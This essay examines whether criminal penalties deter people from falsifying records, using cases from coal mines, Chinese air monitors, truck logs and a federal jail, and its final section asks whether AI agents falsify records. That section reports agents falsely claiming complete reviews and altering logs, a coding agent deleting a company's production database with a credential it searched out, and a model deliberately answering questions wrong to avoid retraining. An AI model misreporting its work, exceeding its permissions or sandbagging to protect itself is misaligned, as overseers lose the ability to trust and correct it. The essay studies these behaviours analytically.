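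In February 2019 prosecutors added Glendal Hardison, who had managed all of Armstrong's western Kentucky mines, to the case. They alleged that he had ordered safety officials to do whatever was necessary to "make the pumps come in", according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *One of the Most Senior Level Former Coal Company Officials in Kentucky*. At trial in 2021, Ron Ivy, a former safety director who had made a plea deal, testified that Hardison told him the dust reading had to come in and production had to stay up. Ivy said he and others had then moved the pumps to cleaner air, according to the Butler Eagle's *Official says he was told to cheat coal dust rules*.

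The jury took about two hours to acquit Hardison and three others, a mine superintendent, a safety director and a section foreman. Their lawyers had argued that none of them had rigged pumps or explicitly ordered anyone to break the rules. The other five defendants reached agreements that spared them felony charges, according to the Associated Press' *4 Ex-Coal Mine Officials Cleared in Kentucky Fraud Trial*. Ivy and another safety official, Steve DeMoss, each got six months' probation for taking pumps off miners before the sampling period ended, the U.S. Department of Justice announced. Prosecutors did not charge Armstrong itself, which went bankrupt in 2017.

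Two other dust cases ended in prison sentences. At Black Diamond Coal, also in Kentucky, inspectors found the monitor running above ground in a first-aid trailer, according to Insurance Journal's *Kentucky Coal Company, Employee Sentenced for Falsifying Dust Samples, Lying* (2023). The examiner responsible for the samples got six months in prison, partly because he had also lied to investigators, and the company got two years' probation. Daniel Tucker, the owner of D&H Mining in Virginia, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit dust-sampling fraud. He got three months in prison and an $80,000 fine, and his foreman got probation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Mine Owner and Foreman Sentenced*.

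### The security chief at Upper Big Branch

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Investigators heard that the mine's security guards had routinely warned staff when government inspectors arrived. Such warnings make other violations harder to detect because they give the mine time to hide them. Hughie Elbert Stover, the chief of security, had told the guards to give the warnings, but he told federal agents that there was no such practice and that he would have fired any guard who did it.

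Stover also had another guard throw away thousands of pages of security records. After grand jury testimony, FBI agents found the papers in a dumpster at the mine, according to the West Virginia Record's *Conviction of former Montcoal security chief affirmed by Fourth Circuit*. A jury convicted him of making false statements and obstructing the investigation, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him $20,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Mine Security Chief Sentenced to Three Years in Prison* (2012). Prosecutors had asked for 25 years, although the sentencing guidelines called for about three, the Associated Press reported in *Ex-Mine Security Chief Gets 3 Years in Blast*.

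The practice that Stover hid mainly benefited the mine's operator, Massey Energy. Its former chief executive, Don Blankenship, later got a year in prison for conspiring to get around mine safety rules, a misdemeanor.

### Who went to prison, and who did not

In the table, the gains are partly inference, because except in the Armstrong case the official accounts say little about motive.

| Case | Who falsified or destroyed the record | Who gained | How it came to light | Punishment |
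|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P/S Dream* | The ship's officers | The operating companies, which avoided proper disposal | Crew members' videos and recording | Captain: 8 months in prison; companies: $2 million |
| *Swift Winchester* | The ship's crew | V.Ships and the engineers | A crew member's disclosure during a Coast Guard examination | V.Ships: $2 million |
| *ASL Singapore* | The chief engineer | The ship's owner | A Coast Guard inspection | Chief engineer: 3 months in prison |
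| Ranbaxy | Staff who reported false test dates | The company | A former executive | Company: $500 million, including civil claims |
| Laboratorios Jaloma | A microbiologist | The microbiologist and the firm | FDA investigators' questions | Import alert on the firm's drugs; no prosecution announced |
| Armstrong Coal | Safety officials who moved the pumps | The company | Miners' complaints | Two safety officials: 6 months' probation; top manager and three others: acquitted |
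| Upper Big Branch | The security chief, through a guard | The mine's operator | Grand jury testimony | Security chief: 3 years in prison |

The people closest to the record are usually the easiest to convict. Witnesses saw Ivy and DeMoss take pumps off miners, and Wang handed over the false books himself. To convict a manager, prosecutors have to show what he knew or ordered, and that may depend on a conversation with few witnesses. Hardison's alleged instruction that the dust reading had to come in could also have been given by a manager who wanted cleaner air. The jury had to decide what Hardison meant in a 2013 conversation from the testimony of a man with a plea deal. Wilson and the other miners could describe what happened to the pumps, but informants at their level are seldom present when a manager gives such an order.

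The captain of the *P/S Dream* was senior enough to give the order and close enough to the work for the crew to know he had given it. The Coast Guard's regulation also makes a ship's master responsible for the oil record book, so he can't easily claim it was someone else's job. At Armstrong, by contrast, prosecutors had to prove that each manager had joined a conspiracy. The pattern is tentative because there are so few cases, and guilty pleas like Tucker's show little about how strong the evidence was.

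Companies are easier to convict than their managers, because American law generally holds a company responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. This may explain why the *P/S Dream*'s operators paid $2 million while the Justice Department announced no charges against the managers who knew about the dumping.

The Upper Big Branch cases suggest that prosecutors can also reach senior people by charging them with conspiring to violate the safety rules. Blankenship was convicted of that, while Stover was convicted over lies and documents. Managers may be easier to link to decisions about production, staffing and ventilation, which they make themselves, than to a false record.

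## How much falsification does the threat prevent?

TRAC counted 12 prosecutions under section 1519 in fiscal 2025, but this probably covers only half a year, because the federal fiscal year starts in October and the count ran to March. At that pace, a full year would have about 24 prosecutions. TRAC's *Prosecutions for 2025* lists 1,041 prosecutions in nine months for wire fraud, which covers many schemes to cheat people by phone or online. That is nearly 60 times as many per month as under section 1519.

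The wire fraud figure counts cases by their lead, or main, charge. If the section 1519 figure does the same, it leaves out defendants whose main charge was something else, such as a ship's engineer accused of a pollution offense. It also leaves out anyone charged only under section 1001 or under a law about one industry's records. The total for false records must therefore be higher than 24, but it is still tiny compared with the number of records. If each of the 75,000 domestic food plants on FDA's inspection list filled in one temperature sheet a day, they would produce more than 27 million a year.

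### Why the count cannot measure deterrence

A low number of prosecutions could mean that the threat deters most people from falsifying records, or that investigators catch few of those who do. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 plants whose owners have a warm morning to hide. In the first, fear of prison stops all but 60 owners from falsifying their records, and investigators catch 20% of them. In the second, 600 owners falsify their records, and investigators catch 2% of them. Both countries report 12 prosecutions.

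Changes in the number of prosecutions are just as hard to interpret. If the second country hires more inspectors, they might catch 10% of false records, and the higher risk of being caught might halve the number of owners who falsify. Prosecutions would then rise from 12 to 30 even though falsification had fallen by half.

Undiscovered falsification isn't counted, so to measure it, researchers need information about the truth from a source the record-keeper doesn't control. To measure what prevents it, they also need a change in the penalties or the checking, so they can compare records from before and after.

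### Certainty and severity

Criminologists studying crime in general have mostly found that a higher chance of getting caught deters people more than a longer sentence does, whereas in Becker's formula doubling either one has the same effect. They have also mostly found that adding years to an already long sentence deters few additional people. One likely reason is that offenders give little weight to punishment many years away. Another is that they often don't know the maximum sentence, whereas the worker at the cheese plant would notice if the inspector started comparing his sheets with the repair invoices.

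Much of this evidence concerns street crime and policing, so it is only a rough guide to record-keepers. An auditor at a large firm probably knows more about the penalties than a car thief does. But a conviction would end his career whatever the sentence, so the extra years might matter even less to him. Comparing auditors' behavior before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 would not isolate the effect of longer sentences, because the Act also changed how the government supervised auditors.

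### Pollution readings in 123 Chinese cities

Chinese air pollution data offer a better test, at least of the effect of checking. Local environmental bureaus used to collect readings from monitoring stations and submit them to the central government, which did not validate them. The central government also judged local officials partly by those readings, which could affect their promotions. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or report a lower number.

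The central government then ordered cities to connect their stations to a system that sends each reading to Beijing in real time. The cities in the study had to connect by the start of 2013 or 2014. The system raises an alert when readings from nearby stations conflict. It also brought new instruments for some pollutants, but the equipment and method for measuring PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometers across, stayed the same. A change of instruments therefore could not explain any jump in reported PM10 on the day a city switched over.

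*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found that reported pollution jumped by 35% on average when monitoring was automated, and that the increase lasted. The study used data from 654 stations in 123 cities and a regression discontinuity design, which compares readings just before and just after a cutoff, here the date of automation. There is no reason to expect actual pollution to jump on that date in city after city.

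The percentage depends on the method. In the 2020 working paper, Greenstone and colleagues divided the jump of 35 micrograms per cubic meter by the average reading after automation, 99.5, which implies that the old system was missing about a third of the pollution. They also trained a neural network on the relationship between PM10, weather and satellite data after automation, then used it to estimate what the stations should have reported before. This gave a smaller gap, with true pollution averaging 29% above the reported figures.

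The falsification also varied by city. Among 74 cities with enough data for separate analysis, 33 had a statistically significant jump, and in 12 the estimated jump exceeded 75 micrograms. Underreporting was more common in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air, where an honest report would have hurt officials most. The earlier figures from many of these cities were too low, but it would be wrong to assume that every city's figures were off by a third.

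Greenstone and colleagues tested other explanations for the jump. Satellite measurements and readings from American consulates in five Chinese cities showed no jump on the dates of automation, which suggests that the air itself had not become dirtier. The researchers also considered whether officials had timed the switch for a season that would disguise their earlier underreporting. In the 84 cities that switched exactly on their deadline, the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms. The new system also required at least 20 hours of data for a daily PM10 figure, up from 12, but this change did not account for the result.

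The figures for other pollutants also suggest that officials had a motive for misreporting PM10. It determined a city's score on the national pollution index more than 90% of the time, so officials had little to gain from misreporting other pollutants. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6% after automation, and reported sulfur dioxide showed no statistically significant change.

Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results from the original data. The results held when they rebuilt the weather data with additional weather stations and changed the statistical controls. In one part of the sample, they found a small jump in the satellite measurements, which would mean the air really had changed a little. They judged the jump too small to matter, and it did not appear in the full sample.

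The study is strong evidence that officials falsified readings when nobody could check them, and that automation stopped much of it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of punishment, because automation both raised the chance of detection and made the numbers harder for officials to change. The results can't distinguish officials who stopped because they feared getting caught from those who no longer had an easy way to cheat.

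### Cotton in the sampler

In February 2016 the environmental bureau in Chang'an, a district of Xi'an, helped to move an automated air-monitoring station. Its staff were not allowed to enter the station, but they secretly copied the key. Li Sen, who ran the district's air monitoring, then stuffed cotton padding into the sampling devices, and his subordinates did the same on his instructions. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports 28 acts of tampering in February and early March. The cotton filtered out smog particles, so the instrument measured the filtered air accurately but sent Beijing readings that understated the pollution. Officials at Armstrong Coal allegedly used a similar method when they left miners' dust pumps in clean air.

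The bureau's director, He Limin, had told Li "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings". He told the court he was under "immense pressure" because performance reviews depended on the readings, according to Caixin's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017).

Comparison with neighboring stations exposed the scheme. On the evening of March 5, PM10 at the Chang'an station fell 41% in three hours, from 361 to 213, while the average at nearby stations rose 14%, according to a summary of the judgment by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law. The ministry's monitoring center noticed the low readings in a routine audit. Two of Li's subordinates went back on March 7 and 9 to delete surveillance footage.

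In June 2017 the court sentenced Li to 22 months in prison, He to 17 or 19 months (Caixin and InforMEA differ), and three others to 15 or 16 months. It convicted them of disrupting a computer system, reasoning that the sampler was part of one. The defendant He argued that he had only acquiesced. That defense might have helped him before the Kentucky jury that acquitted the Armstrong managers. The court also imprisoned two officials from Yanliang, another district of Xi'an. One of them had carried the samplers out of view of the security cameras and then put cotton balls in them.

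After monitoring was automated, local officials seem to have shifted from altering reports to tampering with the instruments. Cui Sheng, an environmental activist, said in Radio Free Asia's *China Holds Five Officials Over 'Falsification' of Air Monitoring Data* that officials who could no longer interfere with the results by computer would "resort to manual operations", and that he had seen water sprinklers around a station near him. But Greenstone and colleagues found that PM10 readings matched the satellite data more closely after automation, so the new tampering did not fully offset the drop in the old kind.

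The Xi'an officials were also clumsy. A 41% drop is easy to notice when readings at neighboring stations rise, but a steady 5% reduction might look like ordinary variation. If every station in a city had a sprinkler beside it, they might all show the same wrong number. The cases that reach court are therefore little evidence of how often careful tampering succeeds.

### Truck drivers' hours

Long-haul truck drivers in the United States have a simpler motive to falsify records, because many earn more by driving farther. Federal rules limit them to 14 hours of work a day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). From 1938, drivers logged their hours by hand, and a transportation secretary called these logs "virtually impossible to verify", as quoted in IIHS's *Electronic log mandate is finally on the books*. In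 December 2017, the government began requiring nearly all of these drivers to use electronic logging devices, which automatically record when the truck is moving.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller examined four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded truck crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. They compared small trucking companies, most of which had to change their practices under the federal mandate for monitoring devices, with eight large ones that had installed the devices years earlier. The University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* reports that companies with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the hours rules after the mandate.

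The 43% figure measures overwork that inspectors found, so it reflects falsification only indirectly. The real improvement may have been greater, because the earlier count of violations probably missed many of the worst offenders. A driver with a well-forged paper log could pass an inspection after 16 hours of work.

Enforcement seems to have mattered too. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' own account in MH&L News, says that the most serious hours violations fell by roughly 36% soon after the mandate, and by more than 50% once the government enforced it strictly. Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals* dates the start of strict enforcement to April 2018. Some companies probably waited until then to install the devices, in which case the further drop would partly reflect better recording as well as the threat of penalties.

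Crashes at small companies did not fall, and may have risen. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. Among single-truck companies, unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely, rose 26%. Scott, Balthrop and Miller suspect that drivers who could no longer exceed their permitted hours drove faster to cover the same distance. The logs probably became more accurate, but there is no sign that this made the roads safer, which was the regulator's purpose.

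### The count slips at the Manhattan jail

Staff at a federal jail in Manhattan could falsify a safety record with almost no effort. Officers in its high-security unit had to look at every prisoner at least twice an hour and initial a sheet for each round. Several times a day they had to count the prisoners and sign a slip with the total. On the morning of August 10, 2019, two employees, Tova Noel and Michael Thomas, found Jeffrey Epstein, a financier awaiting trial on sex trafficking charges, hanged in his cell. The medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. Nobody had made a round since about 10:40 the night before, but the sheets showed one every half hour.

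Noel had signed more than 75 false entries for that shift, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation and Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Custody* (2023). She said she usually filled in the sheets at the start of a shift. The jail's standard practice was to keep a sheet at the far end of each row of cells, so that officers had to walk past the prisoners to sign it, but that night the sheets were at the officers' desk.

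The cross-check on the count slips led to a corrected total but did not reveal that the counts were invented. The midnight slip listed 73 prisoners when there were 72, because staff had moved one out the previous day. A supervisor noticed the discrepancy and corrected the jail's computer records. She believed she had told the officers to count again. The slips for 3 a.m. and 5 a.m. had the right number, but nobody had counted for those either.

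Investigators worked out what had happened from video, computer records and the two employees' admissions. They would have had no reason to look on an ordinary night. Noel told them she had never completed rounds every 30 minutes in that unit, and a colleague said he had seen officers skip them before. In 2026 Noel told a congressional committee that her conduct was the "MCC Way", after the jail's initials, and blamed understaffing and poor training, according to ABC News' *Former Epstein prison guard says her life was upended by conspiracy theories* (2026). She has an interest in spreading the blame, but the inspector general also found that other employees had created false records.

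Prosecutors charged Noel with six crimes and Thomas with four, each carrying up to five years in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Correctional Officers Charged With Falsifying Records On August 9th And 10th*). Neither went to prison. They made deferred prosecution agreements, under which the government drops the charges if the defendants meet certain conditions. Their conditions included 100 hours of community service and cooperation with the inspector general (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). A judge dismissed the case in January 2022 (Rappler, *US judge dismisses case against Jeffrey Epstein jail guards*). Prosecutors declined to charge the other employees.

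The leniency may reflect how much the jail itself was at fault. But it also suggests that the threat of punishment had little effect on a normal shift. Thomas said he was tired and knew the slips were false when he signed them. He stood to gain only some rest, which was apparently enough because discovery was so unlikely. His case would also be missing from a count of section 1519 prosecutions, because he was charged with lesser offenses.

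### Measuring the effect of the penalty itself

Two studies measured how better checking affects pollution readings and truck drivers' hours. Neither varied the criminal penalty while keeping the checking the same, so the share of falsification that the penalty prevents still has to be inferred. Becker's theory and research on other crimes support the view that the penalty has some effect, as does the behavior of Andersen's auditors, who stopped shredding within a day of the subpoena. But none of these shows what percentage of temperature-sheet falsification the penalty prevents.

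In principle, FDA could test the threat's effect directly. It could put sealed thermometers in a few hundred cold rooms, tell a random half of the owners about the 20-year maximum sentence under section 1519, and compare the owners' temperature sheets with the thermometers a year later. The owners could not know about the thermometers, or they would be responding to the checking rather than to the penalty, and a regulator would probably not get permission to install them secretly.

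At the cheese plant, a thermometer that reports straight to the inspector's office would probably do more to keep the binder accurate than adding ten years to the maximum sentence. But the owner could still put an ice pack next to the thermometer, so the inspector would still depend partly on his fear of being caught and punished.

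## Do AI agents falsify records, and would a penalty deter them?

Suppose the AI agent in the cold room gets a reading of 47 at six in the morning. It could write 39 on the sheet, which would be a false agent report. It could also change the agent log, the software's record of its steps, to show 39. Or it could delete the cheese company's sales database while trying to fix a sensor fault. These three acts affect the inspector differently, though people often confuse them. She can check a false report against the true log, but she may not have a true log if the agent altered it. Deleting the sales database destroys data that other people need, but it doesn't necessarily mislead her about the cold room.

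### False reports of finished work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured false reports most directly, in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave agents built on twelve models a folder of files to review, such as a set of mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service, and asked them to describe the scope of their review. The files always fitted within the amount of text the model could handle at once, so no agent had to skip any for lack of room. The researchers then compared each agent's final report with the log of the files it had opened.

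Each model did each of five tasks 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. Agents still missed at least one file in 774 runs, or 67.9%. In 409 of those runs they claimed a complete review, in 213 they did not mention the gap, and in 152 they admitted it. Overall, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, with rates ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The more capable models in a family did no better than the less capable ones.

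The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but anyone reading their reports would have known to look further.

The 80% figure comes from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with the evidence scattered across many files, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model family look worse. They also used another AI model to judge whether each report claimed too much.

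The figure is lower for ordinary programming work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 500 sessions from a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They checked 435 reports, at most one per session, against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%).

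Many "unsupported" claims would not usually be called lies. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check concerned the previous version. The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and under 4% misstated which actions the agent had taken. An agent that overstates what it achieved is like a worker who hears the compressor start and writes that it is fixed. That worker has misled the inspector, but he has not written something he knows is false, as a worker who sees 47 and writes 39 has.

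Users do report the more blatant misstatements. Of the user-reported failures in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 679 (10.3%) involved an agent misstating what it had done. In one case, an agent said it had updated 15 files when one of them was unchanged. Because these reports are all complaints, they show the kinds of failures that occur but not how often agents fail.

### Altered logs

METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, collects cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's wishes. The June 2026 copy of its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44. In 25, the agent both went beyond its task, which METR calls overreach, and acted deceptively. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs.

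These numbers can't be used to calculate a rate, because METR did not draw the incidents from a known total. Eighteen came from its own tests, where staff had found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the ones that looked most interesting in a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Anthropic's large share may reflect its willingness to publish more than how its models compare with others. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behavior, and it acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

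The "none" was the weakest of the four figures, since an agent that erased its log well would be unlikely to appear in a catalogue. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported small-scale alterations to parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from one incident. One incident cannot give a general rate, but this finding supersedes the "none", and the inspector can no longer assume that agents leave their logs alone.

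### The PocketOS database

Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a test copy of the system when it hit a problem with its credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for a key that would let it, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that key to manage web addresses and did not know that it also permitted deletions. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, did not require confirmation for such commands, and the deletion took nine seconds.

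Crane wrote his post more than 30 hours later, when the loss looked permanent. The volume also held its own backups, and the newest other copy he could find was three months old, so bookings and customer accounts from those three months were missing. He spent a Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails.

But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. On April 27 Crane, who had already contacted lawyers, announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said the customer was back "with all their data". Railway had an interest in saying so, but Crane also confirmed the recovery. Railway has since put a 48-hour delay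 on such deletions. The harm was a bad weekend for PocketOS and its customers, and accounts that rely only on Crane's first post make it sound much worse.

The agent destroyed records, at least for a few days, but nothing in these accounts suggests it was trying to hide anything. The command it sent survived, and Crane and Railway both published it. A person who did the same would have no federal matter in mind, so section 1519 would not apply.

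### Why the "confession" is not evidence of intent

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It replied with a list of the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that nobody had requested. Crane presented this as the agent "on the record, in writing", and many news outlets presented it the same way in their headlines.

The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system and had not checked. Even if we take this at face value, a person who wrote it would be admitting carelessness and denying any intent to destroy the live database.

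There is also little reason to take the agent's account at face value. When Crane asked, the agent already had the rules and the command in its context, and a language model can write a plausible account of broken rules from those alone. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces an explanation in a separate computation, after the decision. Nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever drove the decision.

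Self-criticism is also a poor guide to self-knowledge. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify which answer a teenager had written, then learned the truth and explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model, yet its judgments were the most affected by stereotypes.

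Models will even accept blame for things they could not have done. Paul Heaton, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, accused ChatGPT of hacking his email and sending messages to his contacts. The Intercept (2026) reported that ChatGPT correctly denied it, and kept denying it when he said that things would go better if it confessed. He then falsely claimed that a real employee of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had told him about a flaw in the code. ChatGPT eventually endorsed a written statement that accepted the finding. This was one man's weekend experiment, but it shows that a chatbot's confession is weak evidence of what it did.

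A model's account of its own behavior can be more credible if someone has tested it. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, researchers trained a model to write a separate, honest report after each answer, listing its instructions and whether it had followed them. When they compared these reports with what the model had done, they found it very likely to admit violations. Crane had no such test of the agent's account. The better evidence about PocketOS is the sequence of commands, which shows that the agent looked for a key and used it, but not what it had inferred about the volume that the key gave access to.

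### Five conditions, applied to an agent

The threat of punishment deters a record keeper who can be identified, knows the entry is false, has something to lose, faces a real chance of getting caught, and takes the threat into account when deciding what to do.

The first difficulty is identifying whom to penalize. On July 14 the software starts a run of the agent, which queries the sensor, fills in the sheet and stops. The next morning's run has only the information about the first run that the software saved. A worker who writes 39 in July is the same person when the inspector comes in March, and he may have dreaded her visit for eight months, but the run that wrote 39 ended within minutes. The inspector could hold the underlying model responsible, but other customers may be running thousands of copies of it, and the cheese company may have switched to a newer one. An operator can make an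 agent more persistent by giving it a memory, for instance by showing each new run a list of the penalties earlier runs incurred, though the list might not influence the new run.

In some cases, an agent can meet the condition of knowing that an entry is false. When agents in the file-review tests claimed to have read everything, their own working text showed what they had opened. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts have never needed to look inside a mind to find intent. They say courts infer it from conduct or attribute it for practical reasons, and could do the same with AI systems. That may settle the legal question, but a threat can deter an agent only if the information that an entry is false is available when the agent writes it and can change what the agent writes. Many of the claims that Yang and colleagues classified fail this test because the agent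 had apparently misjudged its own work, so a threat against lying would not correct them.

Having something to lose is the condition for deterrence that agents meet least well. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that an agent has no body to confine and can copy its information elsewhere. The loss from a penalty, S, may therefore be zero for an ordinary agent.

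False reports could be much easier to detect from AI agents than from people, because an agent's report can be compared immediately with the log of its work. Yang and colleagues built an automatic checker that makes this comparison. It caught 87% of the claims that the researchers had marked as false or unsupported, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Inspectors of temperature sheets do much worse. The checker's advantage depends on an accurate log, though, and an agent that can alter the log can reduce its chance of getting caught.

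### Do agents respond to stated consequences?

An agent might respond to a threat without feeling anything about it. Models learn from human writing, which often describes people avoiding punishment, so a sentence about consequences could change what a model writes next. Experiments so far have had conflicting results.

In *Law in Silico* (2025), a model played people deciding whether to commit crimes. The simulated crime rate rose sharply when the instructions said that people rarely got into trouble. It fell as the stated punishment grew, and reached zero when the instructions said "serious consequences likely". But the model was predicting what people would do, so these results do not show that a penalty would deter the model itself.

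*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared models with people in a game where players contribute tokens. When players could punish each other, people gave about twelve more tokens in the final round than when they couldn't, while the models gave 0.25 to 2.32 fewer. Some of these models were very small by 2026 standards, so leading systems might behave differently.

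In one test, a stated threat changed a model's answers. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior* quotes MIT Technology Review's account, in which researchers gave GPT-5-Thinking ten simple math questions and told it that it would be wiped and retrained if it got more than half of them right. The model worked out that it should answer five correctly and five incorrectly, and did so. It acted as if it had something to lose, even though it had no savings or body.

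This result is a reason for caution about using threats to make agents honest. The researchers penalized correct answers, so the model could avoid the penalty only by answering incorrectly, and doing so produced a false record of its ability. A penalty for false answers might have made it more careful. But an agent that will falsify to avoid a loss has the same motive the owner had on the morning after the compressor failed.

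Agents may also respond clumsily to a penalty. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulated a market in which AI merchants lost reputation when complaints against them passed a certain level. A perfectly calculating merchant would have lied as often as it could without passing that level. An AI merchant told to do this lied far too often, at a rate of 47% to 77%, and its reputation collapsed. The penalty still protected customers, who could avoid a merchant with a bad reputation, but it did not get the merchant to stop lying.

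*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) notes that earlier work had not systematically tested whether deterrence describes how language models behave. It also cites a study of daycare centers in which a fine for late pickups made them more common, because parents treated the fine as a price. An agent told that a false entry carries a $500 fine might likewise decide that falsely entering 39 is worth $500 when the cheese is worth $100,000.

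Deterrence would be far easier to test directly with agents than with cheese makers, because a test on cheese makers would require hidden thermometers and a regulator willing to allow it. A researcher could give an agent a reading of 47 and a reason to hide it, then repeat the scenario a thousand times, varying only the stated penalty. In some runs, the agent should be told that accuracy matters but nothing about a penalty, so that the researcher can separate the effect of the threat from that of the reminder.

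### A penalty in training

Developers already penalize AI models in another sense. During training, a grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A low score for a false report is sometimes called a punishment, but it works by changing the model, so that later runs behave differently whether or not anyone threatens them. A threat is meant to change one choice without changing the model. In the formula for the keeper's decision, g > pS + m, a threat acts through pS, the expected penalty, while training acts more like a change in m, the keeper's reluctance to lie.

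Training can therefore work even if the agent does not persist or have anything to lose, provided the grader can recognize a false report. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the misleading reviews may come from graders that saw only the final report. An agent that admits it skipped ten files may then score lower than one that claims to have read them all, which would teach the model to hide the gap. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported. Training would then not have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would have appeared only later, on longer tasks. The researchers did not test either explanation, though OpenAI has attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful.

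OpenAI reports that it reduced such claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested came out after that training, but they still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, and in 48.4% they claimed outright to have covered everything. The training may still have helped, since nobody knows how the same models would have done without it. The tasks also differ. A model that has learned to admit that a job is impossible may not have learned to admit that it skipped part of a tedious one.

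Sanchirico objects that penalties reward better hiding, and training an AI model can do the same. If a grader catches and marks down only crude falsehoods, the model may learn subtler ones. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which training on human ratings made models better at convincing the raters without making them correspondingly more accurate.

### Punishing the AI itself

If the agent writes 39 and nobody at the cheese company knew or intended it, there may be no one with the guilty mind that section 1519 requires. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) asked whether the law could convict an AI that does something that would be a crime for a person, when no human is criminally responsible. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, had already proposed three models of liability, one that holds the AI directly liable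 and two that work through other parties.

Abbott and Sarch rejected criminal punishment for AI because it would have serious drawbacks and require radical changes to the law. They preferred modest changes to the crimes that people can commit, and wider civil liability. They still thought that punishing an AI could express public condemnation and might deter the people who build and use it. They answered the usual objection, that an AI cannot be culpable, by pointing out that the law already convicts corporations, which have no minds, and that some offenses require no guilty mind from anyone.

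Their case for deterrence is mostly about deterring people, and that part is sensible. Destroying a model that was expensive to train would hurt its developer, regardless of how it affected the model. But fining the developer would be simpler. Gervais and Nay would attribute an AI's conduct to the people and firms it acts for, rather than make the AI a defendant.

Punishment can also satisfy the public. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) discusses people's desire to see AI punished. Satisfying that desire might matter after a disaster, but it would not help the inspector decide whether to believe next year's records.

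*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists possible sanctions for an AI agent: disabling it, removing it from a register, banning it from some activities, confiscating its assets, and modifying or destroying it. Several of these would be useful even without a deterrent effect. Disabling an agent stops it from writing more false entries, and modifying it, which amounts to court-ordered retraining, may reduce them. But confiscation works only if the agent has assets and acts to keep them.

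*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal entity, the "A-corp", to identify which AI did what. It also replies to the objection that penalties cannot deter AI systems because they do not fear or want anything. An agent pursues goals in the sense that it acts in complex ways that tend to bring about particular results, so a penalty that gets in the way of those results could change its behavior, whether or not it feels anything. An A-corp with an account that its agent needed for its work would be an identifiable record keeper with something to lose if a court fined it.

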